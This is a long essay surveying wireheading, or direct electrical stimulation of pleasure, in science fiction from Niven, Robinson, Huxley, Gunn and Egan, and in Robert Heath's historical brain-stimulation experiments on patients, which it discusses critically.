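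Niven depicts a user in *The Ringworld Engineers*, a 1979 sequel in which Louis Wu, the human hero of the first book, has become addicted to electric current. In the opening scene he is sitting under the wire with a blissful smile when two men break into his home. The novel was nominated for the Hugo and Locus awards, according to Larry Niven Wiki's *Ringworld Engineers (novel)*.

The Hindmost, a deposed leader of Nessus's species, then abducts Louis and Speaker and takes them back to the ring. He expects Louis to obey because he controls Louis's access to the droud. Nessus had threatened to give Speaker too much reward, but the Hindmost can withhold it from Louis. A wirehead normally needs no supplier, but the Hindmost became Louis's supplier by taking him away from his wall socket.

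Louis gives up the wire during the journey, and he is the only recovered addict Niven names in these books. Niven also gives him a reason to stay off it, because the ring has drifted out of position and will eventually strike its star, killing everyone who lives there. Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Ringworld Engineers* notes that this book is about saving the ring, while the first was about escaping from it. Louis recovers while he has a huge, urgent task, which most addicts don't have.

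Louis's recovery changes the idea of the wire that readers had from the 1969 story. Unlike the addicts in that story, he has lived with his habit and can still reason about whether to continue it. The current is now more like a very powerful drug that a determined person can give up, though most users never do.

The animal experiments make one part of this believable. Rats quickly stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers current, so Louis's first hours without it may be easier than a reader would expect. The greater risk is a later relapse, because he still has the wire in his head and is travelling with someone who can offer him a droud.

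### Does the wire breed out its victims?

In the first chapter of *The Ringworld Engineers*, Niven also writes that most human societies at first saw wireheading as a disaster, because it took people away from work and left them to die of neglect. Generations later, they came to see it as a mixed blessing. The people most prone to addiction chose the wire over alcohol, drugs and gambling, and they tended not to have children. By Louis's time, people susceptible to wire addiction had been dying out in this way for eight hundred years.

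This argument from natural selection is sound in form, because a trait that is partly inherited becomes rarer if people who have it leave fewer children. How fast that happens depends on how strongly the trait is inherited and how many fewer children they leave, and Niven gives neither figure.

Suppose that susceptibility to the wire varies from person to person along a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain cut-off becomes a wirehead and has no children. Geneticists estimate the effect with the breeder's equation:

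R = h² × S

Here S is the average susceptibility of the people who become parents minus that of the whole population. h² is the share of the variation that people inherit, which is about half for alcohol dependence according to twin studies. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average.

If one person in ten starts above the cut-off, S is about 0.2 standard deviations, and the average falls by about 0.1 in the first generation. Each later generation has fewer wireheads, so S shrinks and the change slows down. After eight hundred years, or 32 generations of 25 years, about one person in a hundred would still be above the cut-off. If only one in a hundred starts above it, selection is much weaker, and about one in 230 would still be above it after the same eight centuries.

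On these assumptions, Niven's claim holds up reasonably well if wireheading is a severe epidemic and poorly if it is a rare vice. The wire doesn't eliminate susceptible people in either case, so Louis's addiction doesn't refute the claim. However, the calculation favors Niven's claim because it assumes that inherited variation never runs low and that wireheads have no children.

The second assumption is doubtful in Niven's universe, where characters take a drug that lets them live for centuries. Louis celebrates his two-hundredth birthday at the start of *Ringworld*. Selection depends on what happens before people finish having children, and someone who takes up the wire at two hundred could have had a large family long before. Longer lives may also mean longer generations, in which case eight hundred years would contain far fewer than 32 of them.

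A more serious problem is that Niven says the wire selects against people who cannot resist it, but in the 1969 story nobody can resist the current once the plug is in, and the murder of a strong-willed man depends on that. If everyone with a wire succumbs, selection among them cannot favor resistance. It could still act on who chooses to have the operation, removing those who are curious, unhappy, reckless or short of other pleasures. The survivors' descendants would be more cautious about surgery but no better at resisting the current, so a stranger with a tasp could still enslave them.

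Louis's recovery gives Niven a possible answer, because it implies that some users can stop. But the differences between users may not be inherited. The Geneva mice that persisted despite shocks were genetically identical to those that gave up, so breeding the ones that gave up would not have produced a more resistant strain.

Many people of East Asian descent carry gene variants that make drinking unpleasant and partly protect them against alcoholism. This protection comes from how their bodies process alcohol and doesn't require a stronger will. If humans ever evolved resistance to the wire, the current might similarly feel less good to them. It is hard to say what else would feel less good, since food and company act on the same reward system.

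A society could also reduce the number of wireheads much faster than evolution, for example by licensing the surgery or teaching children to despise it. Niven describes attitudes changing over a few generations, and a fall in addiction over that time could result more from changed customs than from changed genes. But he liked to explain things by breeding. In *Ringworld*, Teela Brown's ancestors were all born because of a lottery, and the plot treats her as the product of selection for good luck.

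### Hackers, cyborgs and brain implants

Outside Niven's books, the word soon lost its connection with pleasure. The *wirehead* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, defines a wirehead as a hardware hacker, especially one who works on communications equipment, or as an expert in local computer networks. Such a person can make an Ethernet terminator, the part that closes off the end of a network cable, out of spare resistors. The *wirehead* entry in FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, is the same and is dated 28 February 1995, so this sense is at least that old.

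The Jargon File gives the science-fiction slang as the probable source of the hackers' term "wirehead". Hackers read a great deal of science fiction and could easily have made a joke about colleagues hooked on cables. But they could also have formed the word independently from "wire" and "-head", as car enthusiasts did with "gearhead".

In his Shaper/Mechanist stories of the 1980s, Bruce Sterling used "wirehead" for people who connect their minds to computers or other machines. The connection carries mostly information, and these people may be busier and more ambitious than anyone around them, almost the opposite of Owen Jennison in his armchair. The word also has a different meaning in *Wirehead*, a video game that Sega published in 1995, about a mild family man with a wireless brain implant whose movements the player directs.

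Wordnik's main definition of "wirehead", taken from Wiktionary, is a person with an electronic brain implant. It doesn't mention reward. Wordnik's examples include an artificially enhanced "wirehead" class of geniuses and "wirehead hipsters" who copy and remix digital music. Other examples keep Niven's sense, such as a blogger's summary of "Death by Ecstasy" in which Owen seems to have died of a "wirehead overdose". Writers on artificial intelligence did the opposite of Sterling, keeping the idea of direct reward but not the wire.

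Mike Jay, a British cultural historian best known for his books on drugs, titled his 2026 history *Wireheads*. He uses the word for brain technology in general. By that definition, a patient whose implanted electrode steadies a trembling hand counts as a wirehead, as Owen Jennison does, although the current itself may not give the patient any reward.

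## How did Spider Robinson change the story?

Spider Robinson, an American-born writer who settled in Canada, turned Niven's wire into a method of suicide. His short story "God Is an Iron" appeared in the magazine *Omni* in May 1979, according to Author Wars' bibliography page *God Is an Iron*. Niven had Louis Wu give up the wire that same year. A slightly revised version of Robinson's story became the second chapter of his novel *Mindkiller* (1982).

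Robinson was open about where the idea came from. In the novel's acknowledgements, he calls "Death by Ecstasy" "probably the definitive story on the subject", as quoted in a reader's comment under *The Future’s Right Around the Corner* (Brown, 2020), a look back at the novel on the publisher Tor's website.

### The burglar and Karen Scholz

In Robinson's story, a burglar breaks into an apartment and finds Karen Scholz, a call girl, starving to death with a wire running into her skull. People in this near future can have a jack fitted in the head and plug in for a short spell of pleasure, but Brown explains that Karen has connected herself in a way that will eventually kill her. The burglar disconnects her and stays to nurse her. When she asks how he came to be there, he has to admit that he came to rob her.

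Karen already wanted to die when she switched on the current. Someone starving herself to death would normally have days of hunger in which to change her mind, but the current overrides Karen's desire for food and drink, so her decision holds for as long as it takes to carry out. At first, she is not grateful to the man who interrupts her suicide.

Karen had already decided to die before she used the current. If she had died, her death would have shown only that the current can keep a person to such a decision, not that reward on demand ends all other motivation.

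### Why God is an iron

The title comes from a joke the burglar makes while Karen is recovering. He reasons that if a glutton indulges in gluttony and a felon commits felonies, someone who indulges in irony must be an iron. Karen, who has only heard the last part, asks whether that makes her a pair of trousers with a scorched hole. A language blog at Simmons lists the line under morphology, the study of how words are built, and praises the wordplay. The burglar's rule has some basis in etymology, since "irony" does come from a word for a kind of person, the Greek *eirōn*, a dissembler who was a stock character in comedy.

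He sees the irony in the design of the human brain. He tells Karen that wireheading only refines something old. People can hardly resist white sugar, though it does them little good and a fair amount of harm, and they also smoke, drink and overeat. When Karen objects that the reward system is there for survival, he asks why it most rewards behaviour that threatens survival. He concludes that God either enjoys irony or is "the dumbest designer that ever lived".

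In the usual argument against the wire, that it causes motivational collapse, reward is a fairly reliable guide until the current bypasses the useful acts that normally earn it. The burglar thinks reward was a bad guide from the start. He sees addiction as a general human weakness, and thinks Karen differs only in degree from someone who can't leave a box of chocolates alone.

He overstates his case, because most people feel full and stop eating long before a meal endangers them. His best examples are products such as refined sugar and cigarettes, which manufacturers have made unusually concentrated or easy to consume. A strong liking for sugar was useful to people who found it mainly in fruit and honey.

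So the burglar leaves out a third possibility, that the reward system worked tolerably well in one environment and people then built another. This puts more of the blame on whoever sells the sugar or the wire, and less on God. Robinson's novel also shifts blame toward the sellers when Karen goes after the companies behind the equipment.

The burglar's own behaviour also counts against his theory. He came for things he could sell but ends up looking after a stranger who may report him to the police, and a weakness for poison hardly explains why he would find that rewarding.

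### Two rescues by thieves

*Mindkiller* alternates between two men. Norman Kent, an English professor in Halifax, Nova Scotia, appears in chapters set in 1994. The burglar, now called Joe, narrates the chapters set in 1999.

The novel opens with another interrupted suicide. Norman, whose wife has left him, expects to lose his job and can think of nothing that matters to him. He climbs over the rail of a bridge. When the wind blows off his hat, he spins round to catch it, and a large man grabs his arm and drags him back to safety. Baen has put this first chapter online, from a later edition that moves the date to 2006.

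The man turns out to be a mugger with a knife. Norman flings his wallet and watch towards the harbour rather than hand them over, the mugger gives up, and Norman walks home whistling.

Norman's indifference at the rail looks like a partial collapse of motivation brought on by misery. He has lost every large reason to live but still grabs at a hat, and that reflex gives someone time to reach him. He later says that the hat was "important enough to give up dying for", although he forgot it again at once. Karen's current would presumably have overridden such a small impulse, which makes her harder to save by accident.

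Norman also tells the mugger that he will try again, and within half an hour he no longer wants to. Real people often change their minds too. In a 1978 study, Richard Seiden followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge, and about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes.

The best defence of what Joe does to Karen is that, although he overrides her choice without asking, she can make it again next week if she still wants to. If he had respected it, she could never have changed her mind.

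### From pleasure to memory

When Norman gets home, he finds his older sister Madeleine, who has spent ten years in Europe. She has left a man she loves because she began to suspect he was not what he seemed. One night Norman overhears her crying and asking, "Jacques, who are you? What are you?" Three weeks after her arrival, she leaves a party alone and does not come back. Norman decides that someone has kidnapped or killed her, and he gets back into fighting condition to find out who.

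In the later story, Karen recovers in Joe's hidden rooms under a warehouse and decides to take revenge on the companies that sell wireheading equipment. Joe expects this to get them both killed but agrees to help. He has lost most of his memory and doesn't know who he used to be.

According to Kirkus Reviews (1982), both searches lead to Jacques, who can erase memories and produce the wire's ecstasy from a distance. Norman finds him first, refuses to join his conspiracy and has his memories wiped. Norman becomes Joe, who tracks Jacques down again five years later without knowing that he has done it before. The reviewer also uses the word "wireheading", in quotation marks, so the term for the activity was in print by September 1982.

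Inducing ecstasy at a distance is what Niven's tasp already did, but erasing memory is new. It is also a subtler form of control than the wire. Anyone who walks in on a wirehead can see the cord and the wasted body, but nobody, including Joe himself, can see what has happened to Joe. His motivation is intact: he plans burglaries, keeps up a friendship and falls in love with Karen. Jacques has removed only the knowledge that gave Norman his purpose, so a man who had organised his life around finding his sister no longer knows that he has one.

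Editing memories would be far more useful than the wire to somebody who wants to govern other people. A population of wireheads would do no work and soon die, while people with edited memories could carry on as before, except where their plans conflicted with the ruler's.

### Does Joe's consent count?

Jacques controls the wireheading industry, and his power over memory gives him a good deal of control over everything else. He eventually wants to move minds and memories from one person to another. When he and Joe meet for the second time, he offers what Kirkus Reviews calls "altruistic explanations". Joe also learns that Madeleine went back to Jacques voluntarily, and this time Joe joins him.

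The ending leaves a moral problem, because the same man refused as Norman and agreed as Joe, and in between Jacques removed his reasons for refusing. There is a case for taking the later answer seriously. Norman went to Jacques believing he was confronting his sister's murderer. Joe has better information, and people are entitled to change their minds when they learn they were wrong about the facts.

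But Jacques could have corrected Norman about Madeleine by letting her talk to him, instead of wiping his memory. And if Joe had also refused, Jacques could have erased that refusal and asked again in another five years. Someone with this power can get almost anyone to agree eventually, so an outsider can learn very little from their agreement about whether his plan is good.

The problem is structurally similar to wireheading, because Jacques can produce agreement by acting directly on a person's mind. He may not have tampered with Joe's second answer, but because he could have, the answer is unreliable as evidence. The same would be true of approval from anyone else in his organisation.

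The people the wire has killed never heard the explanations, and Karen was nearly one of them. Even if Jacques's project succeeds, he would have to show why it needed a trade in lethal equipment and why he was the right person to decide that.

Critics disagreed about the book, especially its ending. Kirkus found some good ideas in it, "if not-very-original", but complained of artificial dialogue, dubious psychoanalysing and a dull finish. Dave Langford, in *White Dwarf* in 1985, suspected that Robinson had made the story more intense to distract readers from the coincidences in its plot. Brown had expected a grim revenge story and was delighted when the last part became stranger and more hopeful. The ending is happy if the reader trusts Jacques, but a reader who doesn't will conclude that the villain has recruited the hero.

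### The sequels

Robinson wrote two more novels that favor trust. *The Lifehouse Trilogy* (Robinson, 2007) collects all three, with the publisher's summaries. In *Time Pressure* (1987), a woman appears in a globe of blue light in a snowbound forest and says she has come back in time. Sam, who finds her, notices sinister things about her and thinks he may have to kill her to save the present. He then discovers a third possibility, far better than killing her or losing the present.

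In *Lifehouse* (1997), June Bellamy goes for a walk in a park and comes back with some memories missing. Her partner, Paul, realises this because she had left a message on her answering machine about strange people in the park. June and Paul run from pursuers who can edit their memories and are guarding a secret that could save every human who has ever lived.

In both books the people who seem to threaten the characters turn out to be protecting something enormously valuable. This makes it harder to object to them, because one woman's lost afternoon looks trivial beside the salvation of everybody, but it doesn't show that she agreed to lose it. June's answering machine also shows how little protection anyone has against an editor of memories, since she needs a record outside her own head and has one only by luck.

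### Robinson and Niven compared

Niven's current addicts take up the wire for pleasure, and the public in his 1969 story treats their decision to have the operation as consent to everything that follows. That reasoning fits Karen better than it fits them, because she chose to die. By the standards of Niven's Los Angeles, the burglar who found her should have robbed her and left her there. Robinson begins his story with her rescue and gives her a future in which she can come to disagree with her decision.

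Niven and Robinson both let their wireheads recover, but in different ways. Louis Wu decides on his own to give up the wire during a voyage. Karen needs another person to disconnect her and then look after her until she recovers. Like Louis, she soon has a huge task to absorb her. Staying off the wire would be harder for someone who had an ordinary job, lived alone and still had the jack in place.

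Niven's characters usually blame the addict, unless they discover that someone murdered him, and the man who sold Owen's plug is a minor figure. In *Mindkiller*, Robinson blames the sellers. The burglar's speech about sugar helps to explain why. If nearly everyone is vulnerable, a company that sells the wire is exploiting a known weakness in its customers. Robinson then weakens his case against the sellers by having Joe join the man at the top of the trade.

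Niven gives the technology a good use when Nessus keeps the peace with a tasp. He also suggests that humanity may slowly become less susceptible to the wire, though many people would die in the process. Robinson is much more hopeful, but about sharing memories between minds. He finds no comparable use for the electric pleasure itself, which nearly kills Karen and is the basis of an industry that Jacques runs.

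## What did other writers make of pleasure on demand?

Niven and Robinson both imagined a pleasure so strong that people would starve rather than stop. Earlier writers had imagined effortless pleasure for decades, and many expected its users to go on eating, talking and even working. Before 1969, pleasure in fiction usually came from a drug or a machine that supplied dreams, and rarely from a wire in the head. Kavenna (2026), reviewing Mike Jay's *Wireheads*, reports Jay's view that the first novel about a machine-enhanced brain was E. V. Odle's *The Clockwork Man* (1923), but the clockwork in that book gives its owner extraordinary powers rather than bliss.

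### Soma and the working day

In *Brave New World* (1932), Aldous Huxley described a world state that grows its citizens in bottles and conditions each for a particular job. The citizens treat any remaining discontent with soma, a drug that gives them a holiday from reality without a hangover. The novelist Robert Silverberg quotes the passage on doses in *Drug Themes in Science Fiction* (1974), a survey for the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. Half a gramme is enough for a half-holiday and a gramme for a weekend, after which the user is back "safe on the solid ground of daily labor and distraction".

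Soma users return to work partly because the drug wears off and partly because the state controls the supply. Lower-caste workers collect their ration at the end of a shift. The state makes people do something useful for their reward, much as an experimenter makes a rat press a lever. Soma leaves the motive to work intact but weakens the wish to complain, to be alone or to have something the state does not provide.

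One character, Linda, does take soma without limit. After years stranded on a reservation without it, she comes home, goes to bed and stays on a permanent soma holiday. Her doctor expects this to kill her within a month or two, but he allows it because she has no work to do. She dies much as Niven's Owen Jennison would 37 years later. Huxley apparently accepted that an unlimited supply could end a person's other motives, and thought that a competent government would ration soma for the people it needed.

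Huxley still feared such a government thirty years later. In his Berkeley lecture *The Ultimate Revolution*, Huxley (1962) predicted that within a generation or so there would be drugs to make people "love their servitude". A wirehead with his own wall socket would be of little use to Huxley's dictator, because he would do no work and want nothing the dictator could withhold.

### Contentment without craving

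In Frederik Pohl's story "What to Do Until the Analyst Comes" (1956), a much weaker drug nearly halts a whole society. After a scare about lung cancer, researchers find a cheap and supposedly harmless euphoric, and a company sells it as chewing gum to replace cigarettes. Soon everyone chews Cheery-Gum except the narrator, an advertising man who is allergic to it. The gum is not addictive. In Silverberg's summary, everyone insists they could give it up immediately, but nobody has any reason to.

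Pohl's Cheery-Gum makes people content, and content people see little point in going after more. The usual argument for motivational collapse requires a reward that people prefer to food, company and work, but the gum can reduce motivation without being preferred to any of them. A test that offered an animal two levers would miss this effect, since the animal could take both the gum and the food. Pohl's chewers become indolent and lose their ambition, but they don't starve, because contentment of this kind doesn't remove hunger.

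William Morrison's "The Addicts" (1952) is about a drug's effect on one marriage. A husband and wife keep a lighthouse on an asteroid, and he takes marak, which makes him permanently good-natured. He agrees with everything she says, so every conversation trails off, and she grows irritable for lack of company. He decides to slip her an addictive dose. He still cares about her, but the only remedy he can think of is the drug that worked on him, and he doesn't ask whether she wants it.

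Other writers have doubted that happy people would stop doing things. In the film *What's So Bad About Feeling Good?* (1968), which SF Encyclopedia's *Drugs* lists among stories of artificial euphoria, a virus cheers up New York. The people who catch it become kinder and more energetic, and the authorities look for a cure partly because alcohol and cigarette sales are falling.

Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025) takes a similar idea further. A virus joins almost all of humanity into a single serene mind. The novelist Carol Sturka is among the few who are immune. The joined people are tireless and will fetch her nearly anything she asks for. Unlike Owen Jennison, who starved because he no longer cared about food, they are hungry, and they face starvation only because they refuse to kill animals or even pick an apple.

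### Dreamers tended by machines

Users who lose all motivation need not die if someone else feeds them. Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt used this idea in "The City of the Living Dead" (1930), where people lie in life-support systems and experience engineered dreams. SF Encyclopedia's *Leisure* entry also lists Arthur C. Clarke's "The Lion of Comarre" (1949) and John D. MacDonald's "Spectator Sport" (1950) among stories of total escape by machine. In MacDonald's story, the prospect of endless pleasure motivates people to work for years to earn a permanent place in the machine. Olds's rats behaved a little like this when they worked at one pedal to reach another.

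James Gunn showed how a society might gradually arrive at pleasure on demand. He published three stories in magazines in 1955 and combined them into a novel, *The Joy Makers*, in 1961. In the first, a company called Hedonics, Inc. cures its customers' illnesses in a diagnostic chair and then guarantees them happiness for life in exchange for everything they own.

By the second story, set in 2035, hedonism is the law of the United States. Each district has a Hedonist, who is part doctor, part teacher and part priest. Fantasy Literature's *The Joy Makers by James Gunn* lists some of the techniques he teaches, including substituting, devaluing and suppressing. These are mental disciplines, so citizens still have to work at being happy. The ruling Council wants to replace these techniques with drugs and "realies", a form of simulated experience, and sets out to eliminate the Hedonist who stands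 in its way.

Kirkus Reviews describes the Council's error as substituting pleasure for happiness, which makes the older system sound more wholesome than it is. According to Science Fiction Ruminations (2012), the Hedonists also lobotomise people whose incurable unhappiness threatens to upset others. A government that has promised everyone happiness already has a reason to operate on the brains of people who stay miserable, and the Council's machines are a more pleasant way to do so.

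The third story takes place more than a century later. D'glas M'Gregor, a colonist from Venus, arrives on Earth to find the streets empty. Almost everyone is floating in fluid in a sealed cell, and the Council is now a computer that looks after them. They no longer need to want food or safety, because the computer secures both for them. They depend on it to survive, and would hardly notice if it began to fail.

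Gunn's character D'glas says that it would have been "constant hell to have heaven always available for the asking". Anyone who can have bliss at any moment has to keep deciding against it. Even a careful user who puts the wire on a timer has this problem, although how bad it is depends on how strong the temptation is. Many former smokers, for example, walk past a tobacconist every day without torment. The computer also puts D'glas through a series of invented scenes, and at the end Gunn leaves it uncertain whether D'glas has really escaped.

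The colonists on Venus practise a more pragmatic version of the same hedonism, because life there is too hard for anyone to guarantee happiness. Gunn seems to think that people need difficulty to keep them active. Many of his colleagues agreed. According to SF Encyclopedia, most writers on the theme want the dreamers brought back to reality, even if they object and their rescuers are unscrupulous. Robinson's burglar, who unplugs a woman without asking, belongs to this tradition.

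Evan Hunter defended pleasure-seeking in a 1956 novel, published under the name Hunt Collins as *Tomorrow's World* and later as *Tomorrow and Tomorrow*. In it, two movements compete for a society dominated by television and advertising. The Vikes believe in vicarious pleasure, and the Rees, or Realists, are puritans. SF Encyclopedia calls the book exceptional because Hunter sides with the pleasure-seekers and assumes that sensible people will take pleasure in moderation. His Vikes are harder to defend because they use narcotics that resemble heroin.

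### Cautionary and utopian stories

Silverberg found two attitudes in the drug stories he surveyed. Cautionary writers expect a drug to rot the user's character and then, perhaps, to weaken society until a dictator can take over. Utopian writers expect drugs to give people spiritual or psychological powers they would otherwise lack. The cautionary view dominated until about 1965, when middle-class Americans began taking marijuana and LSD in large numbers. Utopian stories then became much more common.

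He concluded that science fiction follows public opinion. Most of it was commercial writing for a mass market, and he knew many of its writers and judged them no more radical than other educated middle-class people. Older stories portrayed drug users as weak in character, much as mainstream novels portrayed heavy drinkers. The stories became more permissive some time after the public did.

Silverberg illustrates the change with Huxley, who was largely free of these commercial pressures. Huxley tried mescaline and LSD in middle age, and in *Island* (1962) he described an ideal society whose members take *moksha*, a hallucinogen that gives them mystical visions. Silverberg contrasts Huxley's contempt for soma in 1932 with his enthusiasm for *moksha* thirty years later.

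The Berkeley lecture complicates this story of conversion, because Huxley gave it in March of the year *Island* appeared. He had come to admire a drug that he believed showed people more of reality, but he still feared drugs that would make them content with less.

The same distinction appears in the newer stories in Silverberg's survey, hardly any of which are about pleasure for its own sake. In his own novel *A Time of Changes* (1971), a drug lets people read each other's minds in a culture that forbids intimacy. In H. H. Hollis's "Stoned Counsel" (1972), lawyers take hallucinogens to examine evidence. Ecstasy itself is the attraction in R. A. Lafferty's "Sky" (1971), whose characters take a drug before parachute jumps, feel more ecstatic each time, and finally jump to their deaths without opening their parachutes.

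Silverberg's survey covers drugs, not electrical devices, but wireheading fits this pattern. Niven published his first wirehead story in 1969 and Robinson his in 1979, when tolerance of drugs was well established, and the current is lethal in both. Public attitudes may have been more hostile to heroin, the nearest equivalent, than to LSD. Another reason is that a pleasure everyone enjoys in moderation gives a novelist very little plot. The many stories in which pleasure on demand ruins people are therefore poor evidence that it would do so in reality.

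### Devices that work on the user in other ways

In Michael Crichton's *The Terminal Man* (1972), surgeons implant forty electrodes in the brain of Harry Benson, a computer scientist who becomes violent during seizures. The electrodes are connected to a small computer, which is meant to detect the start of each seizure and stop it with a burst of current. The current also gives him pleasure, so his brain learns to start seizures more and more often, until the stimulation can no longer stop them and he kills someone.

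Benson doesn't decide to have seizures and may not want them, but the current reinforces them anyway. He has no lever or plug to hand over, whereas Niven's addicts could in principle ask a friend to lock up the droud. He also doesn't know what his brain is doing to trigger the current. His other motives survive, including his conviction that machines are taking over the world, which his surgeons have given him some reason to believe.

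The idea has some experimental support. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz gave monkeys food whenever a chosen brain cell fired faster, and they learned to raise its firing rate. But a seizure involves a vast number of cells, so Crichton was still speculating. The fault lies more in the implant's design than in pleasure itself. A current that stopped seizures without being rewarding would not have taught Benson's brain to produce more of them.

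In George Alec Effinger's *When Gravity Fails*, a crime novel from the 1980s, people in a future Middle Eastern city plug chips into sockets in their skulls to take on another personality or learn a language. Some chips block hunger, fear and tiredness without giving the pleasure that the wire provides. Marîd Audran, a small-time investigator who prefers pills, resists the surgery for as long as he can, then uses the chips to stay on a murder case.

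Niven's current keeps an addict in his chair by giving him pleasure and masking his hunger. Audran's chips block hunger and other discomforts but give him no pleasure, and he works harder as a result. He could still collapse from lack of food, but he would be doing a job he cared about when it happened. Blocking hunger therefore isn't enough to make a person abandon other pursuits.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem treated engineered feeling as comedy in his tales of Trurl and Klapaucius, two robots who can build almost anything. In "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness", Trurl makes a machine that is delighted by whatever it looks at. Klapaucius is unimpressed, and the machine seems to have little reason to do anything, since everything pleases it equally. In "Altruizine" (1965), Klapaucius comes across beings who have reached the highest possible level of development and could do anything they liked,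 but who lie about in the sand.

In "Altruizine", a drug makes people feel whatever those around them feel. A hermit tries it out, hoping to bring about universal happiness. The result, according to the SF Encyclopedia, is horrific scenes in which people who can no longer ignore another's suffering use brutal means to stop it. The drug gives them a strong motive to end the shared pain but only a weak one to deal with its cause, since driving the sufferer away or killing him also works and is often quicker than helping him.

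### Choosing what to enjoy

In *Reasons To Be Cheerful*, the Australian writer Greg Egan (1997) gives one man too much happiness, then none, then as much as he chooses. At twelve, Mark has a brain tumour that floods him with Leu-enkephalin, which in the story is the brain's main chemical signal of happiness. He vomits several times a day and hardly minds. When his parents break down while telling him that he has cancer, he comforts them.

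Mark stays interested in other things. He reads about physics, writes computer games and runs everywhere. The tumour makes him happy whatever he does, so it rewards no action more than another, and he has no lever to press for more pleasure. The rats that received continuous stimulation for weeks were in a similar position, and they ate normally. But Mark can no longer feel fear, which would have been dangerous if his parents had not been afraid for him.

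The treatment that destroys the tumour also kills every neuron that responds to the chemical. For the next eighteen years nothing gives him any pleasure. Medication keeps him out of hospital, but he takes three hours to get out of bed after waking, and he leaves his flat mainly when he becomes disgusted enough with staying in. Of all the characters in these stories, he most resembles the man in Niven's armchair, although he gets no reward.

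When Mark is thirty, a biomedical engineer named Durrani has a surgical team fill the dead spaces in his brain with an artificial network modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. She expects it to adapt to what remains of his own personality. Instead, he enjoys everything that any of the 4,000 enjoyed. He finds every face beautiful and rates every piece of music at least 18 out of 20. He is horrified when he realises this, because he cannot work out what he likes if he takes pleasure in everything.

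Durrani's team then gives Mark imaginary sliders, one for each kind of pleasure. He tries them on a piece by Beethoven, lowering his enjoyment from 19 to 10, and the music becomes merely pleasant. Mark now has more control over his reward than any wirehead, and could presumably set everything to the maximum and do nothing else. Instead, he uses the sliders to make himself crave fruit rather than salty food. He also takes up running, but never turns up the pleasure far enough to hide an injury.

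To fall in love, Mark turns his interest in everybody down to 3 or 4, then slowly raises it while a stranger browses in the bookshop where he works. Each increase makes him want another. He expected this and keeps to limits he set beforehand. The argument for motivational collapse depends on the user not planning ahead, and Mark shows how planning might work. It helps that his sliders move gradually and leave his mind clear, which the current in Niven's stories may not do.

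Mark decides where to put the sliders based on concern for his health and two rules that he traces to his childhood self, that he shouldn't deceive himself or hurt anyone. He also still feels fear and sorrow, and he doesn't try to remove them. He can choose his pleasures sensibly because he leaves these other parts of himself alone. If Durrani had given him sliders for caution and honesty too, he would have had much less to guide his choices.

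The stranger, Julia, leaves Mark when she understands how he came to choose her. He knows he could make himself happy about it at once, but he doesn't touch the sliders and sits on the floor crying while his dinner burns. Egan has Mark conclude that life without happiness is unbearable but that happiness is not enough as an end in itself. Having the sliders also changes his grief, because he can now be unhappy only by deciding not to stop it.

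## What happened when people were given the current?

Patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, were among the first people to press a button that sent current into their own brains. Heath began implanting electrodes in 1950, before Olds and Milner had published anything. Most of his patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. He concentrated on the septal area, partly because he thought that people with schizophrenia had an impaired capacity for pleasure and that current there might make up for it.

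Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* recounts that some patients who were almost catatonic with despair smiled, talked and even giggled during stimulation. Their symptoms came back when it stopped, so Heath gave a few of them buttons to stimulate themselves.

### A choice of buttons

In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two men who could press buttons to stimulate different parts of their own brains. One had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep without warning, and a counter recorded his choices for 17 weeks. José Delgado, a Yale physiologist who ran similar experiments, summarises the results in *Physical Control of the Mind* (Delgado, 1969). The man pressed the septal button most. It made him feel good, as though he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached one, and he often ended up impatient and anxious.

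He also had a practical reason to press the button, because the current kept him awake. For about four months he wore the device, which had a button for one of the brain's best-known reward sites, and it helped him hold down a part-time job as an entertainer in a night club.

The second man had epilepsy. The button he pressed most often sent current to part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and it made him irritable. He told Heath that the current brought him close to recalling a memory he couldn't quite grasp, and that he kept pressing to bring it into focus. Other buttons gave him more pleasure. (Delgado wrote that the septal button had the highest rate in this man too, which is not what Heath reported.)

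Heath concluded that patients will press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. If a rat had pressed for the same reason as the man with epilepsy, it would have seemed to be enjoying itself.

### Patient B-19

Writers who want to show that people would behave like Olds's rats usually cite a 24-year-old man whom Heath called B-19. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that he had epilepsy and a long history of suicidal depression. Heath let him use a push-button device for limited periods. B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times in others. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and he protested each time the staff took the device away.

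B-19 pressed 1,500 times in three hours, or about once every seven seconds. This was slightly slower than Olds's first Skinner-box rat and a tenth of the rate common in rats with electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus. The staff ended every session, so nobody found out how long he would have continued or whether he would have stopped to eat. His pleasure is also disputed, since *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) suggests that such patients may have wanted the current more than they liked it.

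Heath wanted to make B-19 heterosexual. He showed B-19 a heterosexual pornographic film during stimulation, and later paid a female prostitute to have sex with him while the current was on. American psychiatrists still classified homosexuality as a disorder, so few of Heath's colleagues objected to the aim. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein, whose rats had kept feeding themselves when they had access to the lever, criticised the method in his 1973 book *Brain Control*, partly because a behavioural therapy seemed to get similar results with much less effort.

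Heath called the treatment a success. He wrote that B-19 had since had a ten-month relationship with a married woman and had gone back to sex with men only twice, for money. John Goethe, a Tulane colleague who knew B-19, gave a different account to Colvile (2016) for *The man who fried gay people's brains*. Goethe thought B-19 was "sort of asexual" and said he drifted between jobs and was unhappy about many things. Either way, results from one patient with no comparison case could not have established a cure.

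### Consent, and patients who wanted to please

B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to the experiment. In 1974 a reporter, Bill Rushton, suggested that B-19 had agreed in return for leniency. Goethe said that B-19 had approached Heath for help with his sexuality. Both could be partly right, and even if B-19 had asked for help, facing a drug charge would have made it hard for him to withdraw.

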